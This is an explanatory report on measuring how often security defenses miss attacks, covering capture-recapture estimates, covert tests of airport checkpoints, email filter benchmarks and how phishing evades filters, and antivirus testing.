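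*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to phishing, in which criminals lure people to fake websites to steal their passwords. It compared two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that they captured about 40 percent of the scams, but 80 percent of the blocks of internet addresses that the scams used. The dark figure was thus about 60 percent for scams and 20 percent for address blocks.

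The calculation assumes that the lists are independent. If the police tell the insurers about 30 break-ins that only the police knew about, the insurers then have 180 cases, 60 of them shared, and the formula gives 200 × 180 / 60 = 600. The two lists still contain 320 different break-ins in total, but the estimate of unseen ones has dropped from 680 to 280.

This is positive dependence, and it makes the estimate of hidden cases too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports suspected positive dependence in French disease counts, because the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis in one database are often responsible for notifying the others. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. If the two original lists shared only 10 cases, they would imply 3,000 break-ins. This can happen when people recorded once avoid being recorded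 again. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* gives this as a possible reason why few people appeared twice and the estimate exceeded the accepted range of 1,500 to 2,000. Thieves who change their methods after an arrest would have the same effect.

Researchers recommend using at least three lists so that they can check for dependence, but a third list isn't always enough. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined data on problem drug users in England. Three lists, covering drug treatment, arrests for possession, and probation, named 192,551 people between them. Each of these people falls into one of seven groups, such as those on the treatment list alone or those on all three. The size of the eighth group, people on none of the lists, is unknown. A statistical model can allow for links between the lists, but a model with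 seven adjustable numbers will fit the seven groups perfectly even if it is wrong.

Jones and colleagues fitted four such models, which estimated the number of problem drug users at about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The data gave no way to choose between them. If we treat the lists as a detection system, it found between 21 and 67 percent of problem drug users, depending on the model. The usual rule for choosing a model picks the highest estimate, which is more than three times the published one and which experts consider infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

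Much of the trouble arises because the police and the probation service refer people to drug treatment. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some of the fish from the first net and counting them in the second. They recommend starting from knowledge of how people get from one list to another, which an outside reader of a published estimate rarely has.

Adaptive adversaries add a problem that more lists can't solve. Some attacks are hard for every detector to catch, as in Littlewood and Strigini's account of shared misses, so they appear on few lists or none. If burglars carried out 500 more warehouse break-ins using a method that neither the police nor the insurers could detect, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, and the estimate would remain at 1,000 when the true number was 1,500. Capture-recapture counts only incidents that the sources had some chance of finding,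 and a capable adversary tries to keep its attacks out of that group.

### Catching the same people again

Border researchers use the repeated trials model, which is related to capture-recapture. As the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it, agents either catch a migrant who tries to cross or don't, and a migrant they catch goes home and can try again. Suppose agents catch 30 of every 100 returned migrants a second time. If all 100 tried again, the catch rate is 30 percent. If only half tried again, agents caught 30 of 50, or 60 percent.

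So the answer depends heavily on how many people give up, which the Department of Homeland Security estimates with its own model. GAO found that the department developed this model in 2016 and then for a time neither assessed nor updated it. The department has since published how sensitive its estimates are to its main assumptions and how large their statistical uncertainty is. GAO reported in 2026 that these were the only two of its eight recommendations on border metrics that the department had carried out by May of that year. The U.S. Code requires the department to estimate undetected entries and got aways separately, using several methods where appropriate, which at least lets outsiders see how far the methods disagree.

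### Undetected, late, or unreported

"Hidden" covers three situations, and each calls for a different method.

| A successful attack may be | Who knows about it | How to estimate the number |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported | The victim, but not the authorities | Victim surveys |
| Detected late | The defender, after the harm | Waiting, then counting again |
| Undetected | Only the attacker | Covert tests, random searches, and in part capture-recapture |

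Late detection makes defenses look more reliable in recent figures than they were. If investigators typically need a year to discover a break-in, this year's count will look low until next year, however well the defense worked.

Measurements also depend on whose records are used. In *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, Moore and Clayton (2010) studied how long fake bank websites stayed up. Banks hire "take-down" companies to remove these sites. Sites that imitated a company's own customers lasted 13 hours on average when the company knew about them, and over half were gone before the researchers could check them. When the company didn't know about a site but a competitor did, the average was 112 hours. A company that looked only at its own records would have seen only the fast removals. Even the 112-hour average leaves out sites that no company found.

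### Who gains from the number

People who publish failure rates usually have something to gain from a particular result. Moore and Clayton found that British banks reported phishing losses only after subtracting the money they had recovered, which gave the smallest monetary figure available. Insiders told them that the losses would have doubled if recovery had been less effective. The same banks published large and growing counts of attacks without explaining how they counted them, and security companies did much the same to show how important their products were. Some take-down companies listed hundreds of web addresses that all led to a single hacked site. Moore and Clayton would prefer to count the phishing emails that people receive and read, but they doubted that the large email providers would publish that number, since it would reflect badly on their spam filters.

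Even an honest count depends on what is treated as one crime. Moore and Clayton imagine a gang that sets up a thousand fraudulent domains, buying them with fifty stolen cards from a dozen sellers, then moves money out of a hundred accounts and causes a loss in six cases. This could be counted as 1,000 crimes, or as 50, 12, 100 or 6.

Government agencies face similar temptations. The US border agency calculates its interception rate for serious violations in private cars by dividing the number its officers catch by a projected total. GAO noted that the agency's target for fiscal years 2015 through 2018 was lower than the rate it was already reporting, so it could meet the target without improving. Fox News reported on a study prepared for Homeland Security that put the Border Patrol's capture rate at 55 percent in 2014, up from 36 percent in 2005. The department declined to release the study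 and called the analysis incomplete. That may have been true, but publishing the study would have revealed both the improvement and the estimate that 45 percent were still getting through.

### A checklist for reliability figures

1. What counts as one attempt: a message, a website, a payment, a person or a gang?
2. Does the denominator include attempts that nobody noticed? If so, how did someone estimate them?
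3. Who chose the test attacks, and could the testers change method after a failure?
4. If the defender reports no misses, how many attempts were there? Three divided by that number is the miss rate the record still allows.
5. How much time did investigators have to discover late cases before they closed the count?
6. If the estimate comes from overlapping lists, does one list feed another, and what kinds of attack would appear on neither?
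7. Did the questions, the recording rules or the number of organizations reporting change between the years compared?
8. Does the publisher benefit from a high figure or a low one?

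## How often do airport checkpoints miss weapons in covert tests?

Airport checkpoints are a good source of real miss rates because undercover testers have been trying to get past them for more than twenty years. The best-documented tests are American. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screened about 2 million passengers and 5.5 million carry-on items a day in 2019, according to *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019), testimony to Congress by an official in the department's Office of Inspector General. That office audits the department and runs its own covert tests.

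### A chain of steps

At a standard American checkpoint, an officer first checks the passenger's documents. The passenger then walks through a metal detector or a body scanner, which looks for objects under clothing, while the bags go through an X-ray machine. An officer examines each X-ray image. If the officer sees something suspicious or a machine raises an alarm, officers may pat down the passenger, search the bag or test for traces of explosives.

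Many of these steps must succeed together, so their catch rates multiply, whereas in a layered defense the miss rates multiply. For example, a checkpoint catches a weapon under someone's clothing only if the scanner flags it and the officer doing the pat-down then finds it. If the scanner flags 80 percent of weapons and officers find 80 percent of what it flags, the checkpoint catches 64 percent, which is worse than either step alone. In one real test, a tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down failed to find the fake bomb (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, ABC News).

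### How a covert test works

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) gives the fullest public account of the testing. Planners write a scenario that specifies the threat item, such as a gun or a simulated bomb, and how the tester will carry it. They notify the airport's TSA head and the local police. A tester posing as a passenger then tries to get the item through. Afterwards the testers usually review the test with the officers involved, and an officer who failed must get more training before returning to that task.

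Besides the Inspector General's auditors, two offices inside TSA were running covert tests when GAO reviewed them. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the machines and the procedures. The Security Operations office tested only whether officers followed the procedures, using teams from headquarters and teams based at the airports.

### The results that became public

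In the Inspector General's 2015 tests, checkpoints missed a mock explosive or banned weapon in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96 percent. Fishel and colleagues got this leaked figure from unnamed officials, and CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reported that government officials had confirmed it. The Inspector General's full report is secret.

Testers got through in 67 of 70 tests, too many for bad luck at a good checkpoint to explain. The 95 percent interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 88 to 99 percent. If the true rate were 88 percent, testers would get through 67 or more times in only about one of every 40 such rounds of 70 tests. If it were 99 percent, officers would catch three or more testers about equally rarely.

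The interval accounts only for chance, and the auditors did not test every airport. ABC reported that they tested dozens, but John Roth, then the Inspector General, put the number at eight in *TSA* (Roth, 2015), his testimony to a House committee. That makes fewer than nine tests per airport on average. Roth said the eight airports were of different sizes and the results were consistent across all of them, which makes it less likely that a few badly run airports produced the figure. He could not discuss the numbers, but he said the auditors found "layers of security simply missing".

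The Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. A source familiar with the classified report told ABC News that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The source also called this an improvement on 2015. The department's official statement confirmed only that inspectors had found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and had made eight recommendations. A confidence interval for the 80 percent figure can't be calculated without the number of tests.

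At Minneapolis-St. Paul, officers failed nine of 12 tests, passed two, and had one inconclusive result that seems to have come from a badly calibrated body scanner. Defense Daily took these figures from a local television station, FOX 9, which relied on unnamed sources. Without the inconclusive test, the miss rate was 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 98 percent. Eleven tests are too few to say whether Minneapolis did better or worse than the airports in the 2015 audit.

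| Tests | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, eight airports, 2015 | 67 misses in 70 | Leak, which officials confirmed to CNN |
| Inspector General, 20 airports, 2017 | Misses more than half the time, perhaps about 80% | Leak from one unnamed source |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 9 misses, 2 catches, 1 inconclusive | Leak from unnamed sources |
| Four Inspector General audits of baggage, checkpoints and access to secure areas, 2014 to 2019 | Vulnerabilities every time, no rates | Official testimony |

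The official record contains no percentages, but like the leaks, it describes poor results. Roth listed disappointing covert tests of body scanners in 2011, access to secure areas in 2012 and checked baggage in 2014. The baggage tests showed no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending in between. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the 2015 results did not surprise TSA because its internal tests had produced similar results.

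### When screeners know a test is coming

Some of TSA's own tests showed higher detection rates. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. TSA officials attributed the difference to airports' trouble keeping the tests secret, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. Officials at seven of the ten airports that auditors contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize, and some borrowed staff from other government agencies. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reported that the earlier detection rates were unreliable and probably too high.

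After TSA redesigned its tests in 2016, airport teams still recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters teams did for the same scenarios. GAO compared about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018, and found that the gap exceeded TSA's own limit in each of the three six-month periods. For checked baggage, the gap was within the limit.

GAO's staff also watched 22 of these tests. Officers passed every airport-run test the staff saw and failed many of the ones run from headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that officers often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. TSA was reporting the airport-run scores to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of its officers' performance.

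Such leaks are an old problem. Defense Daily covered a 2009 Inspector General's report on a TSA message that described covert testers and their methods to airports. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the Inspector General that the tests had been compromised.

TSA's Inspection office designed its newer tests to avoid these problems. It chooses airports at random within the categories it wants to study, tells the local TSA head just before starting, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round, before word can spread. It ran 280 tests of one scenario, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about six percentage points. The results are classified.

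### Why people miss what they rarely see

Screeners who know that a test is under way may do better partly because they expect more weapons, not just because they try harder. Experiments on visual search show that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

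In a later set of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people can distinguish targets from harmless objects just as well when targets are rare, but they want more evidence before reporting one. An agency makes the same trade between misses and false alarms when it sets the threshold on a polygraph, but screeners shift their threshold without anyone deciding that they should.

A simple model shows why they might. Suppose every bag gives the screener an impression of how suspicious it looks, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless bags and one for bags with weapons. The peaks are d standard deviations apart. If a share r of bags contain weapons, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total lies this far above the average harmless bag:

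d/2 + ln((1 − r)/r)/d

With d = 3 and weapons in half the bags, the threshold that makes a screener right most often is 1.5, and the screener misses about 7 percent of weapons, as the volunteers did. With weapons in one bag in a hundred, that threshold rises to about 3.03. In 10,000 bags, 100 of them with weapons, a screener who kept the old threshold would miss 7 weapons and wrongly flag about 660 harmless bags. With the new threshold, the screener would miss 51 weapons but flag only 12 harmless bags. The volunteers missed 30 percent, so they raised their threshold only part of the way to 3.03.

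Psychologists have debated how far the effect extends outside the laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that it largely disappeared when people could change their last answer, which suggested that many misses were hasty button presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching images resembling luggage X-rays still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in newly trained TSA officers.

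Targets are much rarer at real checkpoints than in the experiments. Even if all 12,000 covert tests from 2017 had involved a carry-on bag, officers would have met about one test in every 170,000 bags, and real bombs are rarer still. Officers who recognize a tester know that one of the next few bags probably holds a weapon, which is closer to the conditions in which the volunteers missed 7 percent. That could account for some of the gap between airport-run and headquarters-run tests.

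Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole 96 percent, though. It affects how officers read images, while Roth blamed the 2015 failures on technology and procedures as well as human error. The effect of rarity can also be partly remedied. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through long stretches in which targets were rare. TSA was slow to learn how well its X-ray operators were doing. According to HSToday, GAO found that airports' reports of operator assessments were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014.

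### Do the testers know too much?

Defenders of the checkpoints often say that the testers are unrealistically good. In 2013 John Pistole, then the head of TSA, told a House hearing that the agency's red teams (staff who play the attackers) were "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things better than the best real terrorists. After the 2015 leak, officials implied much the same about the Inspector General's testers. But The Washington Times (2015) reported that Roth told a Senate committee his testers were ordinary auditors with no specialized background in this work. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Pistole was talking about TSA's own teams two years earlier.

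Even untrained auditors have advantages over a terrorist. They don't face prison if an officer stops them, which probably keeps them calm, and their bombs don't have to work. ABC News' *Bomb Parts Pass Checkpoints at 21 U.S. Airports* reports that when investigators took bomb components through checkpoints, TSA called the scenario "highly implausible" because so much could go wrong with making a bomb from household goods. A test also ends at the checkpoint, while a real plot has to get past intelligence agencies beforehand and perhaps air marshals or other passengers afterwards. Real attacks on aircraft are rare. The chance that a plot to destroy an aircraft would succeed is therefore much lower than the 96 percent miss rate at the checkpoint.

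The choice of scenarios can also raise or lower the measured miss rate. GAO found that Security Operations chose its scenarios largely by judging which procedures officers tended to get wrong, which would raise the rate. The Inspection office said it generally did not test weaknesses that were already well known, which would lower it. Roth said the 2015 audit tried to test the checkpoint as a whole under real-world conditions.

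An adaptive adversary would target a checkpoint's weak points, so tests that avoided them would make the checkpoint look safer than it is. TSA's Security Operations office seems to have left at least one such gap in its tests. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used the faster lanes for travelers TSA considers low-risk, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for 2017 involved those lanes.

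For the checkpoint to meet the 99.995 percent standard, nearly all real attackers would have to do far worse than the auditors. If only one in ten could do as well as the auditors and officers caught all the others, the checkpoint would still miss almost 10 percent of attackers, about 1,900 times the rate the standard allows for 1,000 attempts.

### How long the holes stay open

Covert tests can let defenders fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and TSA has sometimes done this. After tests showed that X-ray operators struggled with certain kinds of objects, the agency tried asking passengers to take larger electronic devices out of their bags. Officers detected more threats during the trial, and TSA adopted the procedure nationwide.

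Other repairs have been slower. In 2015 TSA set up a process for dealing with vulnerabilities that no single office could fix alone. The Inspection office submitted nine, three of which directly concerned checkpoints or checked baggage. By September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them, according to GAO. One had closed after two years because the office responsible changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of those had waited four to seven months for TSA to assign someone to them. TSA put interim measures in place for some. It was also slow to carry out the Inspector General's recommendations. By June 2019 it had completed one of the eight from the 2017 tests, Bumgardner told Congress.

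The most recent audit concerns a weakness that the Department of Homeland Security may have created when it stopped making passengers take off their shoes. The department, under Secretary Kristi Noem, ended that rule on July 8, 2025, several years after the "shoe bomber" plot of 2001 had led to stricter screening. It said that better technology and other layers of security would make up for the change. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari's auditors then ran covert tests at checkpoints and came to doubt that the scanners could detect threats in footwear. On August 26, Cuffari sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rarely used warning about an urgent problem, according to Capitol Releases. He issued the classified audit on November 1.

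CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that TSA's leaders could not see one of the key findings and that Cuffari's requests to lift the restriction went unanswered. Letters obtained by CBS News show that the department classified the finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people: three members of Congress, two of the Inspector General's staff, seven department employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. TSA had 90 days to say whether it accepted the findings and what it would do about them. Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote in a memo of March 4, 2026, that his office had received no evidence of this. A month later, after Noem had left office, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA withdraw the policy, as reported in WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy*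 (2026).

According to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, spokespeople for the department and TSA called the report misleading and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the change had not made airports less safe. A thousand tests could be enough to estimate a miss rate to within about three percentage points, if the testers tried the kinds of threat that worried the auditors and the screeners did not know the tests were coming.

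## How much spam and phishing gets past email filters?

Email testers can collect tens of thousands of real attacks in a couple of weeks, whereas airport auditors judged checkpoints on a few dozen attempts. The best filters do extremely well in these email tests. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026*, describe a test by their employer, Virus Bulletin, a British company that compares security products. One filter missed only 1 of 11,004 phishing emails, a miss rate of about 0.009 percent, less than twice the 0.005 percent that the 99.995 percent standard allows. Filters appear to do worse when measured in people's own mailboxes, and there is very little data on messages written for one particular victim.

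### How a filter decides

A filter runs several checks on each message, and attackers have found ways around all of them. The filter combines the results into a score that determines whether the message goes to the inbox, goes to the junk folder, or never arrives.

Many filters first check the reputation of the sending server, using blocklists of network addresses that have sent spam before. Some attackers get around blocklists by sending from networks that also send too much legitimate mail to block. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, studied mail that reached thousands of organizations in January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021, using data from the security company Barracuda Networks. Three networks owned by Amazon and Microsoft sent 31 percent of the phishing emails, but they also sent about 60 percent of the legitimate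 mail. Other attackers keep changing networks. Luo and colleagues found 132 networks where phishing made up at least 2 percent of the mail in at least one of the three months, but only nine reached that level in all three.

Filters also check whether a message comes from the domain it claims to come from. Domain owners can publish a list of servers allowed to send their mail (SPF), sign their messages cryptographically (DKIM), and tell recipients what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC). Many legitimate organizations never set this up properly. In January 2020, only 30 percent of the legitimate messages in the Barracuda data passed DMARC, compared with 10 percent of the phishing messages. A filter that rejected every message that failed to pass DMARC would have stopped 90 percent of the phishing and 70 percent of the legitimate mail.

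Emails sent from a stolen account pass the authentication checks automatically. Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, traced a set of phishing attacks on 93 universities over more than three years. The attackers sent their emails through universities' own systems, using the passwords of staff and students.

Filters also use classifiers trained on earlier spam to examine an email's content. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, found that 47 percent of a sample of 386 phishing emails put text inside an image, where a program that reads only text will miss it. Some attackers leave the message nearly empty and put the scam in an attachment. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analyzed 2.9 million phishing emails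 from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that nearly two-thirds of the attached PDFs were fake company invoices. These asked the victim to make contact offline, typically by phone, which leaves the filter no link to check. By their count, such requests rose from 6.7 percent of invoice-themed phishing in 2015 to 46.9 percent in 2025. Rewording also helps attackers. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's filter caught 98 percent of a set of archived phishing emails, but only a little over 80 percent after a language model had rewritten them.

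Filters also follow links and open attachments, so attackers add more steps between the email and the phishing page. Răileanu and Luca describe a purchase-order email that apparently came from a hijacked business account. It passed all the authentication checks, and Microsoft's filter gave it a low spam score. The attached Word document contained a link to a phishing page hosted on GitHub, a reputable site for sharing code.

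The last check relies on users to report suspicious messages so that the provider can remove copies from other mailboxes. It works only after an attack has reached someone. In the March 2026 Virus Bulletin review, Răileanu and Luca describe attackers who inserted fraudulent links into a French tourism institute's genuine newsletter. The testers saw those messages for about five minutes.

### What the tests find

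Virus Bulletin's June review covers 16 days in May 2026. The testers sent each filter the same 97,781 spam emails in real time, mixed with 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. Project Honey Pot, Abusix and MXMailData supplied the spam. The testers counted 11,004 of the spam emails as phishing because they contained a link to a phishing or malware site. The table shows six of the eleven filters.

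| Product | Spam caught | Phishing emails missed, of 11,004 | Legitimate emails blocked, of 1,177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 1 | 0 |
| Bitdefender | 99.982% | 7 | 0 |
| Coro | 99.925% | 18 | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 53 | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 645 | 2 |
| Rspamd (free version) | 68.013% | 4,973 | 39 |

In Virus Bulletin's testing, Bitdefender's filter missed about one spam email in 5,600 and one phishing email in 1,600. The median product caught 99.95 percent of spam. The industry as a whole may do worse, because half of the vendors tested chose to keep their results private.

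A good score in one test doesn't guarantee a good score in the next. Coro's filter missed a quarter of the phishing emails in the March review and 0.16 percent in June. The free version of Rspamd missed 22 percent in March and 45 percent in June. The leading filters are steadier. Virus Bulletin (2025) reported that Bitdefender's filter caught every phishing email in the December 2025 test. Even one miss in 11,004 emails is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000.

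Filters used to miss much more phishing. In Virus Bulletin's March 2013 test, according to iTnews' *Test shows anti-spam products less effective*, more than half of the 19 products missed at least 10 percent of the phishing emails, though 17 still earned an award. In June 2026, only one of the eleven public products missed that large a share. The comparison is rough because both the products and the spam have changed since 2013.

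A miss rate of 0.02 percent still lets through a lot of spam when the volume is large. At a company that receives 50,000 spam emails a day, ten would reach inboxes. A provider that receives a billion a day would deliver 200,000 of them, or 73 million a year.

The test also leaves out targeted attacks, which worry security staff most. Project Honey Pot collects spam at decoy addresses that no real person uses. Those addresses attract bulk mail, but an attacker targeting a particular accountant has no reason to write to them. That attacker can also open an account with the accountant's email provider and send drafts to it until one reaches the inbox, which the test doesn't capture.

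### What reaches real mailboxes

Companies that sell filters publish conflicting figures from live mail. Microsoft (2026) says that from February to April 2026 its Defender filter missed 59 percent fewer serious threats than the best rival gateway. Gateways screen mail before it reaches Microsoft's filter. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* reports on 696 trials of Proofpoint's gateway at customers' sites between July 2025 and April 2026. In the median trial, Microsoft's filter let through 27.1 percent of the threats that Proofpoint's had blocked. Proofpoint estimates that about 408 advanced threats per 1,000 users get past Microsoft each year, which would be about 11 a day at a company with 10,000 employees.

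Microsoft and Proofpoint mostly judge threats with their own detectors, so a phishing email that neither recognizes appears in neither count. Microsoft also can't see what a gateway has already blocked. Proofpoint measured Microsoft's filter only on threats that it had caught itself, so Proofpoint's own filter was bound to score 100 percent. Companies that agree to try a rival's product may also be the ones unhappy with their current filter.

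Microsoft has also changed its definition of a miss. When it began publishing these comparisons in July 2025, it counted a miss against a rival gateway only if nobody stopped the threat before delivery or removed it shortly afterwards. It applied a stricter rule to its own filter, counting every threat that reached a mailbox. By June 2026, it counted a miss against a gateway for any threat the gateway had not detected before delivery.

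Microsoft also reports that products that scan mailboxes after its own filter increase the amount of malicious mail caught by only 0.13 percent on average. That could mean that Microsoft's filter misses very little, or that the other products miss the same messages, just as the firewalls in Frei's data often missed the same attacks.

Proofpoint says it misses about one threat in every 5 million messages and catches 99.999 percent of threats, which means it misses one threat in 100,000. The two claims agree if about 2 percent of messages are threats. The first figure sounds fifty times better because it counts harmless mail in the total.

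Luo and colleagues offer the best academic measurement. Over three months, the organizations they studied received just over 800,000 phishing emails among roughly 4 billion others, or about one in 5,000. That 0.02 percent matches Bitdefender's miss rate on spam, but like a bank's loss rate, it is a share of all activity, so it can stay small even when many attacks get through.

Luo and colleagues could not calculate a miss rate because they had no count of the phishing emails that filters blocked. If filters had missed 0.02 percent, attackers would have had to send these organizations about 4 billion phishing emails, nearly one for every genuine email that arrived. If filters had missed 2 percent, attackers would have had to send 40 million.

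The figure of 800,000 arguably overcounts misses because it includes messages that Microsoft had put in the junk folder. It also undercounts them because it leaves out phishing without a link and anything that Barracuda's detectors failed to recognize. In a trial lasting four and a half months, a new Barracuda detector based on the study's findings found 3 to 5 percent more attacks than the existing detectors had.

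Extra filters do not seem to have helped these organizations much. About 75 percent of them used an additional filter in front of Microsoft's, and those organizations received about 75 percent of the phishing in January 2020. But organizations that attract more attacks may be more likely to buy extra filters, in which case the filters may have helped more than it appears.

The delivered phishing was also varied. Lohn pointed out that a thousand copies of one attack may count as a single attempt, since they tend to succeed or fail together. In January 2020 the 218,079 delivered phishing emails belonged to 67,176 separate campaigns, an average of about three emails each, though the largest 1,000 campaigns accounted for over 40 percent of the emails.

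Smaller studies can look more closely at individual mailboxes. *PiMRef* (2025) examined 9,369 emails from three volunteers at one institution, who reported six real phishing messages, or about one in 1,560. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 700 to one in 4,300, and the count leaves out any phishing the volunteers did not recognize. Because real attacks were so rare, the researchers also sent the volunteers fake ones. None reported falling for the fakes, but they had agreed in advance to receive some.

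### Why filters aren't stricter

As with the polygraph, a stricter threshold causes more false alarms, and there can be many of them because an ordinary company receives far more genuine mail than phishing. Suppose a company receives 100,000 genuine emails and 1,000 phishing emails a day, and its filter misses one phishing email in a thousand. Tightening the filter might halve the misses, stopping one more phishing email every two days. If it also blocked another 0.1 percent of genuine mail, the company would lose 100 real messages a day, or 200 for each extra phishing email stopped. Some of those might be orders or job applications.

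Virus Bulletin accounts for this trade-off by subtracting five times the false alarm rate from the percentage of spam caught. A product needs a final score of 98 for the basic award. In March, Rspamd Premium caught 98.484 percent of spam but blocked four of 845 legitimate emails, which cut its score to 96.133 and left it without an award. A filter that caught all spam but blocked one legitimate email in 200 would also fail.

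The test is much better at measuring misses than false alarms. Nine of the eleven products in June blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate emails, but by the rule of three their actual false alarm rates could be as high as 0.25 percent. At the company in the example, that rate would mean 250 lost messages a day. Proofpoint claims fewer than one false alarm in 30 million messages, and a tester would need about 90 million legitimate emails with no false alarms to confirm that.

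Filters can be somewhat stricter when they send suspected spam to a junk folder, because users can still find genuine messages there. Microsoft generally sends spam to the junk folder and quarantines messages it considers malicious. But users can also open a phishing email that the filter was unsure about and sent to junk.

### Why a small residue still pays

Spammers can tolerate filters that stop nearly all their messages because sending more costs almost nothing. *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study, measured how rarely spam leads to a sale. Computer scientists in California infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, nearly 350 million emails produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails. The orders would have brought in about $2,700. Because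 the researchers intercepted only a small part of Storm's traffic, they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

A spammer can offset a better filter by sending more email. If the filter halves its miss rate and the spammer sends twice as many emails, the same number get through. The extra volume costs the spammer little, while other people pay for the servers and filters and spend time deleting the messages. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants behind them took in about $200 million worldwide.

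Phishing can be profitable with far fewer successes than spam. One stolen password may give an attacker access to a bank account or a company's network, unless the login also requires a phishing-resistant key. One opened attachment may install malware that other defenses then have to catch. Attackers can therefore put more work into each message, but having to research each victim and write a plausible email has limited how many people they can target individually.

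Language models can now do much of the writing for targeted phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) evaluates 17,916 emails that five models wrote for attacks based on victims' public social media posts. More than 98 percent of GPT-4's emails passed the test for persuasiveness. Two openly available models did worse on credibility, passing less than 60 percent of the time. These tests rated the writing and did not measure how many of the emails would get past a filter or fool the person who opened them. But an attacker who can produce thousands of tailored emails no longer has to give up careful targeting to reach many victims.

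## Why do computers get infected when antivirus tests show near-perfect scores?

When malware gets past an email filter, the antivirus program on the recipient's computer is usually the next defense. Laboratories test these programs all year and publish excellent scores. AV-TEST (2026), a German laboratory, reports that in May and June 2026 products blocked an average of 99.9 percent of 224 new threats. Yet programs that people use every day miss more than these scores suggest. Researchers in Montreal supplied 50 people with laptops running a well-known antivirus product, and within four months they found malicious or unwanted software that the product had missed on one laptop in five. The laboratory measures the share of known threats that a product blocks, whereas the Montreal researchers counted what ended up on people's computers, including software that the owners had installed without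 realizing it.

### How antivirus software recognizes malware

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures, patterns of code taken from malware that analysts had examined. Signatures rarely flag harmless files, but they can't match malware that nobody has examined, and an attacker can defeat them by changing the code. Polymorphic malware changes its code automatically, so each victim may receive a slightly different file. *13 Security-Pakete unter Windows 11 im Langzeittest für 6 Monate*, an AV-TEST press release published by Mittelstand Cafe, reports that about 75 percent of newly discovered malware shows signs of AI-driven polymorphism, but it cites only unnamed "worldwide studies" for the figure.

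Modern antivirus products also use cloud reputation. They look up a file or web address on the vendor's servers, which collect reports from millions of other computers. A file that a million customers have run without trouble is probably safe, and one that no customer has run is suspicious. But a small company's new accounting program is also unfamiliar, so blocking every unfamiliar file would cause many false alarms.

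Behavior monitoring watches what a program does once it starts. If an unknown program begins encrypting every document on the disk, the monitor can stop it. But by then the malware is already running, and legitimate backup software may also encrypt many files in a short time, so the monitor could mistake it for malware.

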